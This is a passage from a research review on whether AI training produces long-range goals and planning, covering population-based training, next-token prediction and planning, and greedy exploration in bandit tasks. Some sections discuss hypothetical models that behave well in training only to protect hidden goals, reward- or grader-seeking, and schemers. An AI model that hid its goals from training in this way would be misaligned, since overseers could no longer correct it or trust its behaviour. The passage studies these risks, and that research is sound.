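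Carlsmith discusses a company that rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, he thinks, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. But the model might instead learn to pursue the company's approval, which would lead it to act differently wherever the company misjudges an action. For example, if the judge is a programmer who overrates flashy features, an agent that wants to attract users will earn less reward than one that wants a high score, so training will favour the second agent. When judges are imperfect, this kind of reward should be more likely to teach a model to predict long-term consequences than to care about them.

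Even so, this is probably the most likely route, because developers want systems that are useful over long periods and have good reason to build such rewards on purpose.

A short-term agent can also act for the long term as part of a bargain. Someone might offer the collector stamps today if it can guarantee a payment tomorrow, and the collector would then make sure the money is in the account in order to get today's stamps. An observer who saw only the saving might wrongly conclude that the collector has long-term goals.

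### Selection by an outer loop

Many training set-ups have a second process that compares several learners and decides which to keep. Suppose a hundred stamp collectors each learn from their daily rewards, and every fifty days the designers replace the fifty least successful with copies of the fifty most successful. Each daily update still uses only that day's reward. But a collector that happens to invest early in its supply will have more stamps by day fifty, so the designers will copy it.

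*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration of this effect. The "shift" in the title is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. In the paper's reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and earns the following rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
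|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but reduces the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should learn to defect.

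Agents that learned only from these updates almost always defected. The team then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the best-scoring fifth. This loop scored each agent only by its reward on the last step before the comparison. In large populations with frequent comparisons, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though every inner update still favoured defection.

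A longer time span explains part of this result. When the team used a different outer loop, which raised the total reward over the steps it covered, cooperation appeared only if it covered more than one step. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit.

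The same kind of correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and with γ = 0 it should learn to defect. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated, but this required a specially chosen start, in which the agent had one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect the failure in practice.

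In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made that guess worse but removed the random variation from the other number at the next step. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while population-based training often pushed them above 0.5. The learner was lowering its present score to make its future task easier.

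The team could largely prevent both failures by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, another got the benefit. The fix did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both what users liked and which users stayed. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed the users faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Users would have changed somewhat under any algorithm in this simulation, so the result is about how much change population-based training added.

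These experiments show that selection can favour far-sighted behaviour even when every inner update is short-sighted, but not that it produces far-sighted goals. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single adjustable number that set the chance of defecting, which is too simple to represent a goal or a plan. A sceptic could argue that the stamp collectors have no goals or plans either, since the outer loop copies whatever habits worked in the past. A possible reply is that a collector that plans would adapt faster when conditions changed, so selection would eventually favour it. But planning beats good habits only if the planner's predictions are accurate enough, and outside toy problems they might not be.

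It is also unclear how strong the outer loop is in ordinary AI development. Researchers try different settings and keep the models they like best, which is a form of selection. But choosing the best of 1,000 training runs amounts to about ten yes-or-no decisions, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network many thousands of times. Carlsmith expects these informal outer loops to be too weak to matter much.

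Later work has adopted the paper's term. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applies it to a model that summarises its own summaries, which differed from the text it had trained on. The model had no incentive to cause this shift, and the team did not systematically measure how much harm it did. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, still links the effect to reward and lists it as one of two main problems that arise when a system's data change. How far the outer-loop result applies to large language models remains an open question.

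### Could gradient descent lengthen a goal?

A model could also acquire longer-range goals without an outer loop. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps, so it passes up the others and gets less reward than it could. Training could fix this by making it want all stamps, or by making it care about blue stamps indefinitely. In the second case, a collector that understood training would pick up every colour for now, to keep training from changing its goal before it could pursue blue stamps freely. The longer-range goal would raise today's reward, so training might select it.

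Longer-range goals are hard to reach by gradient descent because each small step follows only improvements available close to the current model. Let h be how far the goal reaches beyond the episode and s how well the model understands its situation, and suppose the gain in reward is roughly h × s. If both start at zero, a small increase in only one adds no reward. Even when s is large, a slightly longer goal may not help. If training will last for months, a collector whose goal extends only to next week has no reason to behave as training rewards for the sake of that goal, and its interest in next week may reduce its reward today.

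Carlsmith shares this doubt. He guesses that no tiny change to the connections in a man's brain would turn him from wanting to spend time with his family to planning for the far future. In people, values and abilities are also hard to separate. An animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause will probably do the work worse than someone who enjoys it. If AI systems are similar, a model with a hidden long-range goal might earn less reward than one whose goal is the task itself.

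He doesn't rule the route out. People's intuitions about what small steps can achieve have been wrong before, notably about whether eyes could evolve. A weak long-range drive might also arise for some other reason, alongside many other drives, and training could then gradually strengthen it because it leads to reward. This seems more plausible to me than a jump from a short-range goal to a long-range one, but something else would still have to produce the initial drive.

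### The case for short-term models

Pretraining does little to encourage long-range goals. Pretraining on fixed text is consequence-blind, meaning that the model's predictions don't change the text that follows, so doing worse on one word can't help it do better on a later one. A somewhat longer-range goal would only compete with prediction, unless it extended beyond both pretraining and the later training.

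The argument also applies to fine-tuning, the later stages that turn the pretrained model into a product. By then the model already understands language and many ethical ideas, and its developers can tell it what they want. The easiest correction is to train it to follow instructions it already understands. Learning a goal that spans years would seem to require years of feedback, so the model should acquire the goal of doing what its developers ask long before it could acquire a goal that spans years.

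This argument is strong for pretraining but weaker for fine-tuning, because it does not distinguish pursuing a distant result from being skilled at achieving it. A model can learn from text how companies grow and careers develop without receiving feedback that takes years to arrive. Light fine-tuning might then be enough to make it pursue a distant result, even if badly.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, express a related doubt about long-range scheming, partly because the future is very hard to predict. If forecasts become unreliable over longer periods, a better planner gains less from looking further ahead. They consider their claims unproven but more likely true than false.

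*h1* (2025) supports the view that long tasks are hard to learn from their final results. It analyses a simplified task in which the model earns a reward only if every step is correct. The useful signal shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows, because fewer attempts succeed. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, about one attempt in nine gets through ten steps, but only about one in 70,000 gets through fifty.

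The same analysis shows that training can get round the problem by starting with short tasks and lengthening them, or by rewarding each step. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) similarly found that rewarding only the final answer produced no progress on extremely hard maths problems, but rewarding completed segments of the work did, using one reference solution per problem. Short-range feedback can therefore build skill at longer tasks.

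Other replies to the short-term case question how much long-range work differs from short-range work. Most long tasks offer some feedback along the way, and people are bad at distant planning too, so AI systems need not be at a disadvantage. Much of what looks like long-range strategy may also be ordinary reasoning about a long-range question, as when someone writes a ten-year plan in an afternoon. Forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply might be different, because those skills may depend on feedback that takes much longer to arrive.

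### Attempts to test for longer-range aims

Murphy and Kinniment (2022) tried to detect far-sightedness in language models by asking them to choose at random between two answers. Answer A might be a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and answer B a polite offer of help. They measured only how likely the model was to produce "A" or "B" as its next token. Because both letters are harmless, the researchers reasoned that a model that avoided "A" must be anticipating the abuse it would have to write afterwards.

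On 1,088 such prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models tested, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, leaned clearly towards the helpful answer. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. The same was true of the InstructGPT models when both answers were helpful or both were toxic.

Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a short-sighted model could produce the same result. It might have learned to avoid words that appear near offensive text, and so avoid the letter "A" without anticipating what came next. They planned a follow-up comparing prompts that let the model answer with just a letter and prompts that required it to repeat the whole answer. If it avoided the toxic option more strongly when it had to repeat the text, anticipation would be the better explanation.

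The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers had expected far-sightedness to come from RLHF, but most of the InstructGPT models they tested had learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated responses. The prompts reused about 32 pairs of answers in about 25 templates, so the results are less certain than the number of prompts suggests. Even a clear positive result would have shown only that a model looks ahead within one response, which is a much shorter range than that of a goal extending beyond the episode.

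More recent work has focused on whether models seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instils beliefs in models and examines how their behaviour responds to different authorities, including the user and the grader. Its "grader gap" rose during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, though the paper considers several alternative explanations. Even if o3 did become more concerned with the grader, this would not show whether it cared only about its present grade or also about future ones.

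*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* compares two motivations that it describes as very similar. A model might want only the reward that reinforces its current action, or it might want reward for a broader "self", such as every model that shares its weights. If these motivations are that similar, a fairly small change in what the model counts as its own reward could extend its aims far beyond the episode.

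Good behaviour in training would not reveal such a change. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, describes three kinds of motivation that could each lead a model to perform as well as possible in training. The model might want influence over its future deployment, or something close to it, such as reward. It might want something that this influence would let it achieve, which would make it a schemer. Or it might have a mix of other motives that happen to produce the right behaviour together. To distinguish these, a test would have to offer the model a real choice between reward now and influence later, without the model recognising the offer as a test.

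## Does next-token prediction leave a language model unable to look ahead?

The chess and Sokoban networks learned to look ahead in games where careless moves lose. Pretraining seems to demand much less of a language model, which only has to predict the next token. However, the error at one token also affects what the network learns to compute at the tokens before it. This is a reason to doubt some critics' conclusion that such a system can only improvise.

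### How a later error changes an earlier computation

Most current language models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer applies the same weights to produce a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position use the hidden states at earlier positions, but not later ones.

For a text made of tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the pretraining loss is a sum over positions:

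L = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n, where ℓ_i = −log p(x_{i+1} | x_1, …, x_i)

The training loss is a sum with one term for each token, and a term is small if the model gave the true next token a high probability. Training lowers this sum. Within one stretch of training text, the sum does not discount later tokens, so an error at the five-hundredth token counts as much as an error at the first.

Suppose a story contains the sentence "Anna hid the key in the blue tin" and, forty words later, "She came back for the key and opened the". At the first "tin", the model only has to predict what follows, probably a full stop. Forty words later, it has to predict "tin". Attention at the later position reads the hidden state at the earlier one, so the prediction depends partly on what the model stored there. If the model gives "tin" too low a probability, training traces the error back through attention to the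 earlier hidden state, calculates how changing that state would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights to produce a more useful state in similar passages.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by giving the weights a separate name at each position, θ_i, although all the copies are equal. The gradient, which tells training how to change the weights, is then

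∇L = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

With three positions, the sum has six terms.

| | Error at position 1 | Error at position 2 | Error at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | direct | through attention | through attention |
| Computation at position 2 | none | direct | through attention |
| Computation at position 3 | none | none | direct |

The gradient terms that run through attention train the model to store information that helps it predict later tokens. If storing the key's location raises the loss at the full stop by 0.01 and lowers the loss at "tin" by 0.5, the total loss falls by 0.49, so training favours storing it.

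During pretraining, the document supplies each next token, a practice known as teacher forcing. These terms therefore run through the hidden states and never through the model's choice of word, so none of them rewards steering the story towards an easier ending.

### Preparation or by-product

A hidden state can help predict later tokens even if the network did nothing to prepare for them, because information that helps predict the next token often helps with later ones too. Wu and colleagues call this information "breadcrumbs". They use the term "pre-caching" for when the network computes something that later positions need but the present one doesn't.

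To tell the two apart, they trained pairs of models, one in the usual way and one with what they call myopic training, which leaves out the gradient terms that run through attention. The myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to help predict later tokens. If the myopic model predicts worse, the gap shows how much pre-caching helped.

The first experiment used a synthetic task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin flip. On tails, the correct output is x. On heads, it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A two-layer transformer would have difficulty calculating ten sines at once when heads comes up. It does better to calculate one sine at every position and store it, even though that sine is useless for the output at its own position.

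The ordinary models learned to do this. When every flip came up heads, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.0074, while the myopic model had a loss of 1.26, no better than always answering zero. When only 1% of flips came up heads, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10, after scaling for how rarely heads occurred. Even then, training taught the network to store sines, though about nine in ten went unused, since the chance of no heads in the next ten flips was 0.99^10, or 90%.

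Ordinary language seems to require much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's architecture on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that had no access to earlier positions. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provided about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one near the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but fell behind as the text went on.

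The team also fine-tuned models from the Pythia family, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. The models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so these runs show what a model loses when training stops rewarding preparation. That may differ from what a model would lack if training had never rewarded preparation. All the passages were again 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparing far ahead. Even 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the weak result for GPT-2 is little evidence of what larger models do.

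### When the training text gives the plan away

Rewarding a model for preparing for a later token has no effect if the model can easily predict that token without preparing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) base their case against next-token training on such tokens.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks a model trained to predict the next token never learns the right plan. This differs from the more familiar argument that small errors accumulate over a long answer. A model with that problem may have learned the right plan and only failed to carry it out, in which case a program that checks the model's work and backtracks could correct the errors.

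Their example is a path-finding task. Several arms lead out from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. Each node has a random number for a name, and the model receives the links in shuffled order. Suppose the links are 7→12, 12→40, 40→9, 7→3, 3→58 and 58→21, with 7 as the start and 21 as the goal. The answer is 7, 3, 58, 21. The only difficult choice is whether to go to 12 or 3 first, and the model can settle it by working backwards from 21 to 58 to 3.

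In training, however, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it is predicting. To predict 58, it only has to find the link that begins with 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to work backwards only from the first step, and that single token gives little guidance. A procedure that gets four links right and one wrong lands on an arbitrary node, so it scores no better than one that gets every link wrong. If there were ten possible operations to try at each of five links, only one combination in 100,000 would work.

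The researchers tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model learned to reproduce the answers to its training graphs, which numbered up to 200,000. On new graphs of the same shape, each found the right path about as often as if it had picked an arm at random. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong arm. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later paper on the same task, notes that the failure occurs even with two arms of five nodes.

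Two changes to the training helped. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model had to write the path from the goal back to the start, even models trained from scratch learned the task. The second change kept the usual order but replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the shortcut no longer worked. Models usually failed to learn the task this way, but on some of the easier graphs they solved new examples. In those cases they learned the nodes near the goal first, as one would expect if they were working backwards.

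The architecture can represent the solution, and gradient descent finds it when the examples have a different form, so neither is the source of the failure. The failure is also compatible with what Wu and colleagues found. Their synthetic task rewarded preparation because the sines were hard to calculate at the last moment. In the path task, the later nodes are easy to look up at the last moment, so errors on them don't train the network to prepare.

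It's harder to say how much ordinary text resembles the path task. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to write a resolution from the conflict and backstory already on the page, without learning to choose the backstory before writing the conflict. They acknowledge that this would be difficult to test. If it does happen, the weakness would show mainly when the model has to write a good opening itself. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a wrong guess at the decisive early token can lead to a series of errors. But real text, unlike the path task, also contains many worked solutions in which the reasoning comes before the answer.

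### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning in ordinary language, because the second line has to end on a particular sound and its earlier words have to make sense with that ending. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, writes them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

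The team broke down the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line on "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The team could also make the model use an unrelated word, such as "green", but only by intervening at the line break.

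In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, the model with the "rabbit" feature injected wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." The whole line leads up to "rabbit", whereas a model that was only improvising might have added the word to the end of an unrelated line.

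Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned ahead in the others, or the method may have missed the features. They say their tools give a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The case still shows that a language model can plan a line ahead. But pretraining alone may not have taught Haiku to do this, because the model also went through later training.

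In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same ability in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for planning inside the network. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that make the later one fit.

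Some of their tests required planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models choose it. In a similar test, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they didn't use that number early enough to choose the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

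The couplets showed less evidence of planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed properly about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that track the approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the last word of the first line, which supplied the sound it needed to rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended on the new sound about 40% of the time, so the stored sound did affect the ending. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the altered lines and had the models finish them, while still pushing them towards the new sound. They produced the new rhyme no more often than when finishing the original lines, so the words written under the new plan had not made the new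 ending any more likely.

Even the largest of these models showed no strong backward planning over a whole line. But in a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that became active a little early and may have helped set up a short phrase like "in the night".

Part of the contrast with Haiku may come from differences between the tests. Lindsey and colleagues injected a single word, and few lines can end sensibly on "rabbit" unless the earlier words prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen injected a sound, which many words share, so a line might need little or no adjustment to end on one of them. The models also differ in their training and probably in size, and one experiment on each model can't separate these causes.

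Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested fourteen models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to extract information from a hidden state. A probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word, especially in the larger models, even though that word came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

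To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the hidden state at the line break with the one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the ending changed to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, although with only five pairs of prompts the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 48% and 78%. In the other thirteen models, the ending hardly ever changed. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even where the probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was among the thirteen.

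*What's the plan?* (2026) also compares open models and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's. But Ma and Rui report that its experiments located the planning information at the last word of the first line in most models with up to 30 billion parameters.

A model that looks back at the rhyme word when it needs it may still be able to plan ahead. The word remains in the text, and looking it up late takes little computation, much like looking up the next link in the path task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan. If a model fails to write "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and "accountant" becomes easy to predict. They also suggest, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning on a model's own output might push harder towards planning, since the model then has to continue from its own poor choices.

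### Longer plans in written reasoning

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to plan in its written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that reasoning the model has worked out before writing it. The paper's method, Tele-Lens, trains a small network to predict the final answer, the next few tokens, or the total length of the reasoning from the model's hidden state at each reasoning token.

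Xu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same twelve kinds of task using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each run with the average of its group. They expected the second model to show about as much planning as one could hope for on these tasks.

One of the tasks was parity, in which the model must determine whether a given digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so in principle the network could compute the answer before it starts writing. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer as the model counted through the last digits. Guessing would give 0.5.

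| Model | After the third-last digit | After the second-last digit | After the last digit | Highest value after counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion model trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The answer became readable only when the count was complete, even in the model trained on the task. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points in a set of links belonged to the same loop. The answer again became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

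Parity is a severe test because missing one matching digit makes the answer wrong. A person counting the digits one by one wouldn't know the answer early either. But the probes found only short look-ahead in other tests too. When they predicted upcoming tokens, the correct token was among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy generally fell at later positions. They could predict the length of the reasoning only on tasks where it depended on the length of the question.

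On questions that mainly required knowledge, the probes could often read a rough answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. This early guess was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to reply without reasoning, so it probably wasn't the result of a finished plan. Still, when Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the early guess was confident enough, its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points. The model skipped reasoning on 16% of the questions in one common-sense test and on none of the parity problems.

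A probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read, so these results don't prove that the answer was absent. For parity, the models also scored close to chance when they had to answer without writing anything down, which is further evidence that the answer was absent.

The parity result doesn't contradict the rhymes in Haiku, because the two tasks need different amounts of computation. To choose "rabbit", the network must find a word that rhymes with "grab it" and fits a line about a carrot. It can search for both at once within the fixed number of layers it applies at each token, and the plan it stores is a single word. Parity needs a long chain of small steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer has trouble fitting such a chain into one pass through its layers, but it can write an intermediate result such as "three so far", read it back at the next token and continue.

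The same approach would solve the path task. The model could first write the path backwards from the goal, one short step at a time, which the experiment with reversed answers shows networks can easily learn to do. It could then copy the difficult first step, which had seemed to require foresight, from what it had already written.

Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model much better at long tasks without making it plan further ahead inside its network. GRPO rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers, and the model could get that reward by writing out its count. The training did not require it to compute the answer any sooner. A task that limited how much the model could write might push it to plan more internally, although a transformer might still fail at parity.

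A model's written explanation isn't always an accurate record of what the network computed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but one group of features had actually estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. On parity, though, the model's answer became readable only as the written count finished, so the writing seems to have been part of the calculation.

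This makes next-token prediction an unlikely explanation for the crontab patch. The agent needed only to write something like "other code in this file may also call xrange" before it edited the function, not to foresee the library's whole future in a single pass. Training on programmers' discussions exposes a model to many such remarks. Whether the agent writes one depends on what its later training rewarded and on how much room its instructions and token limit leave.

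## Do language models choose greedily when they are tested?

A language model that can write out a plan may still choose whatever looks best now. Researchers have tested whether models will try an unfamiliar option, pass up a tempting first move, or wait for a larger sum of money. Models have sometimes done badly on each of these tests, but "greedy" describes a different failure in each.

### Trying unfamiliar options

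In a bandit task, named after the slot machine, a player might have ten buttons and fifty presses. Each button gives random rewards that vary around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. A new button will often give less than the best one found so far, but if it turns out to be better, the player can press it for the rest of the game. Trying a new button is therefore worth more early on than at the last press.

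A standard method for such tasks, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is how many of them went to that button. After 11 presses, a button with four presses gets a bonus of 1.10 and one with seven gets 0.83. A button with no presses gets an infinite score, so UCB tries everything once. It always takes the button with the highest score, which makes it a greedy policy too, but its score includes something for what the player could learn.

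Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this game to three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried 40% of the ten buttons on average and the other two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten presses and then kept to buttons they had already tried. A player pressing at random would have tried nearly every button.

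A player that never tries a third of the buttons can still lose little. The researchers drew each button's average reward uniformly from between 0 and 1, so the best of ten buttons gives about 0.91 on average and the best of six or seven gives about 0.87. A player that could identify the best button it had tried would lose only about 0.04 points per press. A player that settles on a poor button after a lucky early reward could lose far more. This is an easy mistake in the main version of the game, where the rewards from a single button have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of the averages.

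With twenty buttons, the two larger models tried at most 45% of them, yet they finished with less regret than UCB. Regret is how much less a player earns than it would by always pressing the best button. Schmied and colleagues attribute the result to how short the game is. UCB spends its first twenty presses trying each button once, which leaves only thirty to use what it has learned. As in the coin game with few rounds, a choice that looks short-sighted can earn more.

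The labels on the buttons also affected how many the largest model tried. When the researchers replaced the colours with numbers, it tried almost 90% of the buttons when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. If the model simply gave later rewards little weight, changing the labels should have made no difference.

Separately, the smallest model tended to copy its history. When one action appeared there many times, the model chose it again 96% of the time, even if another had earned a higher reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the action with the highest reward in its history instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from pretraining on existing text. The copying has nothing to do with time, though it looks like a stubborn preference for a known option.

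### Computing the right choice and making another

To find out whether the models failed to see the benefit of exploring, Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write down the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. In 87% of cases, the button with the highest score in the model's calculation was the right one. But after those correct calculations, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for this second figure.)

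In one published example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave every untried button an infinite score, but wrote "We'll explore these later" and pressed green again.

The model had the result of a far-sighted calculation, so an inability to compute the benefit can't explain its choice. The choice also doesn't clearly show a preference for early reward, because the model was told to follow a formula and didn't. Still, the errors weren't random, and something drew the model towards familiar options. While several buttons remained untried, a random slip would often have landed on one of them and counted as correct.

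Reinforcement learning reduced this pull but didn't remove it. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on games the models had played themselves, and the training signal for each press counted all the later rewards in the fifty-press episode. Regret fell for both models. The smallest model's coverage of ten buttons first dropped and then rose. After 30,000 updates, it covered roughly half the buttons, about 12 percentage points more than at the start. The copying habit also weakened. With few repeats in the history, the share of choices going to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%.

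This gives modest support to the claim that gradient-based learning favours the short term, since the objective covered the whole game and the model still explored too little. The support is only modest because training has few examples of the benefit of new buttons when the model rarely tries them. When the researchers added a point for each untried button, coverage rose from 50% to 70% and regret fell further. Like the overseer's approval in MONA, the extra point immediately rewards a step that may help only later.

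Imitation worked better still. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter model to copy 32,000 games played by UCB, and its regret came close to UCB's, even without written reasoning. Since the model could learn this from examples, its architecture can't be what forces it to be greedy. In another test, the software made the models try every button once before choosing freely, and the largest almost matched UCB. It could choose well once it had information about every button, but it didn't gather that information on its own.

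### Later tests of exploration

The Gemma 2 models are small and date from 2024, but later work has found similar behaviour elsewhere. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work to one of two others in each of 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, agents usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that partner was the worse one. The UCB algorithm mostly chose the better partner while still checking the other occasionally.

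Making the output more random doesn't seem to fix this. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two-option games and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A higher temperature changed how the behaviour looked, but the underlying strategy stayed rigid. In one game, both options paid out a quarter of the time, so sticking to either didn't lower the expected payout. The other game, where the options paid out 75% and 25% of the time, is a better test of whether rigidity does harm.

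Written reasoning may not stop models from choosing greedily either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. A second model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore. These ratings did not correlate with how rare or novel the next choice was, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground it covered. Letting the models reason strengthened their bias against exploring, whereas it had made the Gemma models explore more. The tasks may explain the difference, because a bandit player can see which buttons remain untried, while a model in a biochemical search has to work out what would count as new.

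Instructions also seem to matter. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models given only a broad goal often committed early to worse options, which suggests that they don't infer the need to explore on their own. A person given the same broad goal might also not realise that the game rewards experimenting.

If training lowers a model's regret, the model may have learned to settle on a good option more efficiently without learning to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) tests for this by comparing the choices of trained models with those of UCB and a purely greedy rule, and reports an "emergent exploitation bias".

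### A tempting first move

In a bandit task, the player has to find out what reward each option gives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. Their agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for instance, an agent would go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The software supplied the true result of every possible move, and each question had at least one path to its answer. The researchers varied only the rule for choosing moves, keeping the same language model (by default, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters).

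Under the single-step rule, the agent scores each available link and follows the highest-scoring one. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores. Under the look-ahead rule, the agent follows each link for two steps before comparing the totals.

The team's own method, FLARE, simulates 16 paths of up to three steps. It has a language model rate whole paths against each other, then credits each rating to the path's first move. The agent makes only the best first move and plans again from its new position, so a mistaken forecast commits it to one step at most.

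Wang and colleagues also identified trap moves at the start of each path. A trap scored among the best moves on the single-step rule, but after taking it the agent either couldn't reach the answer or needed a much longer route. There was always another first move that led to the answer.

| Rule | Took a trap on the first move | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Accuracy on the ComplexWebQuestions set |
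|---|---|---|---|---|
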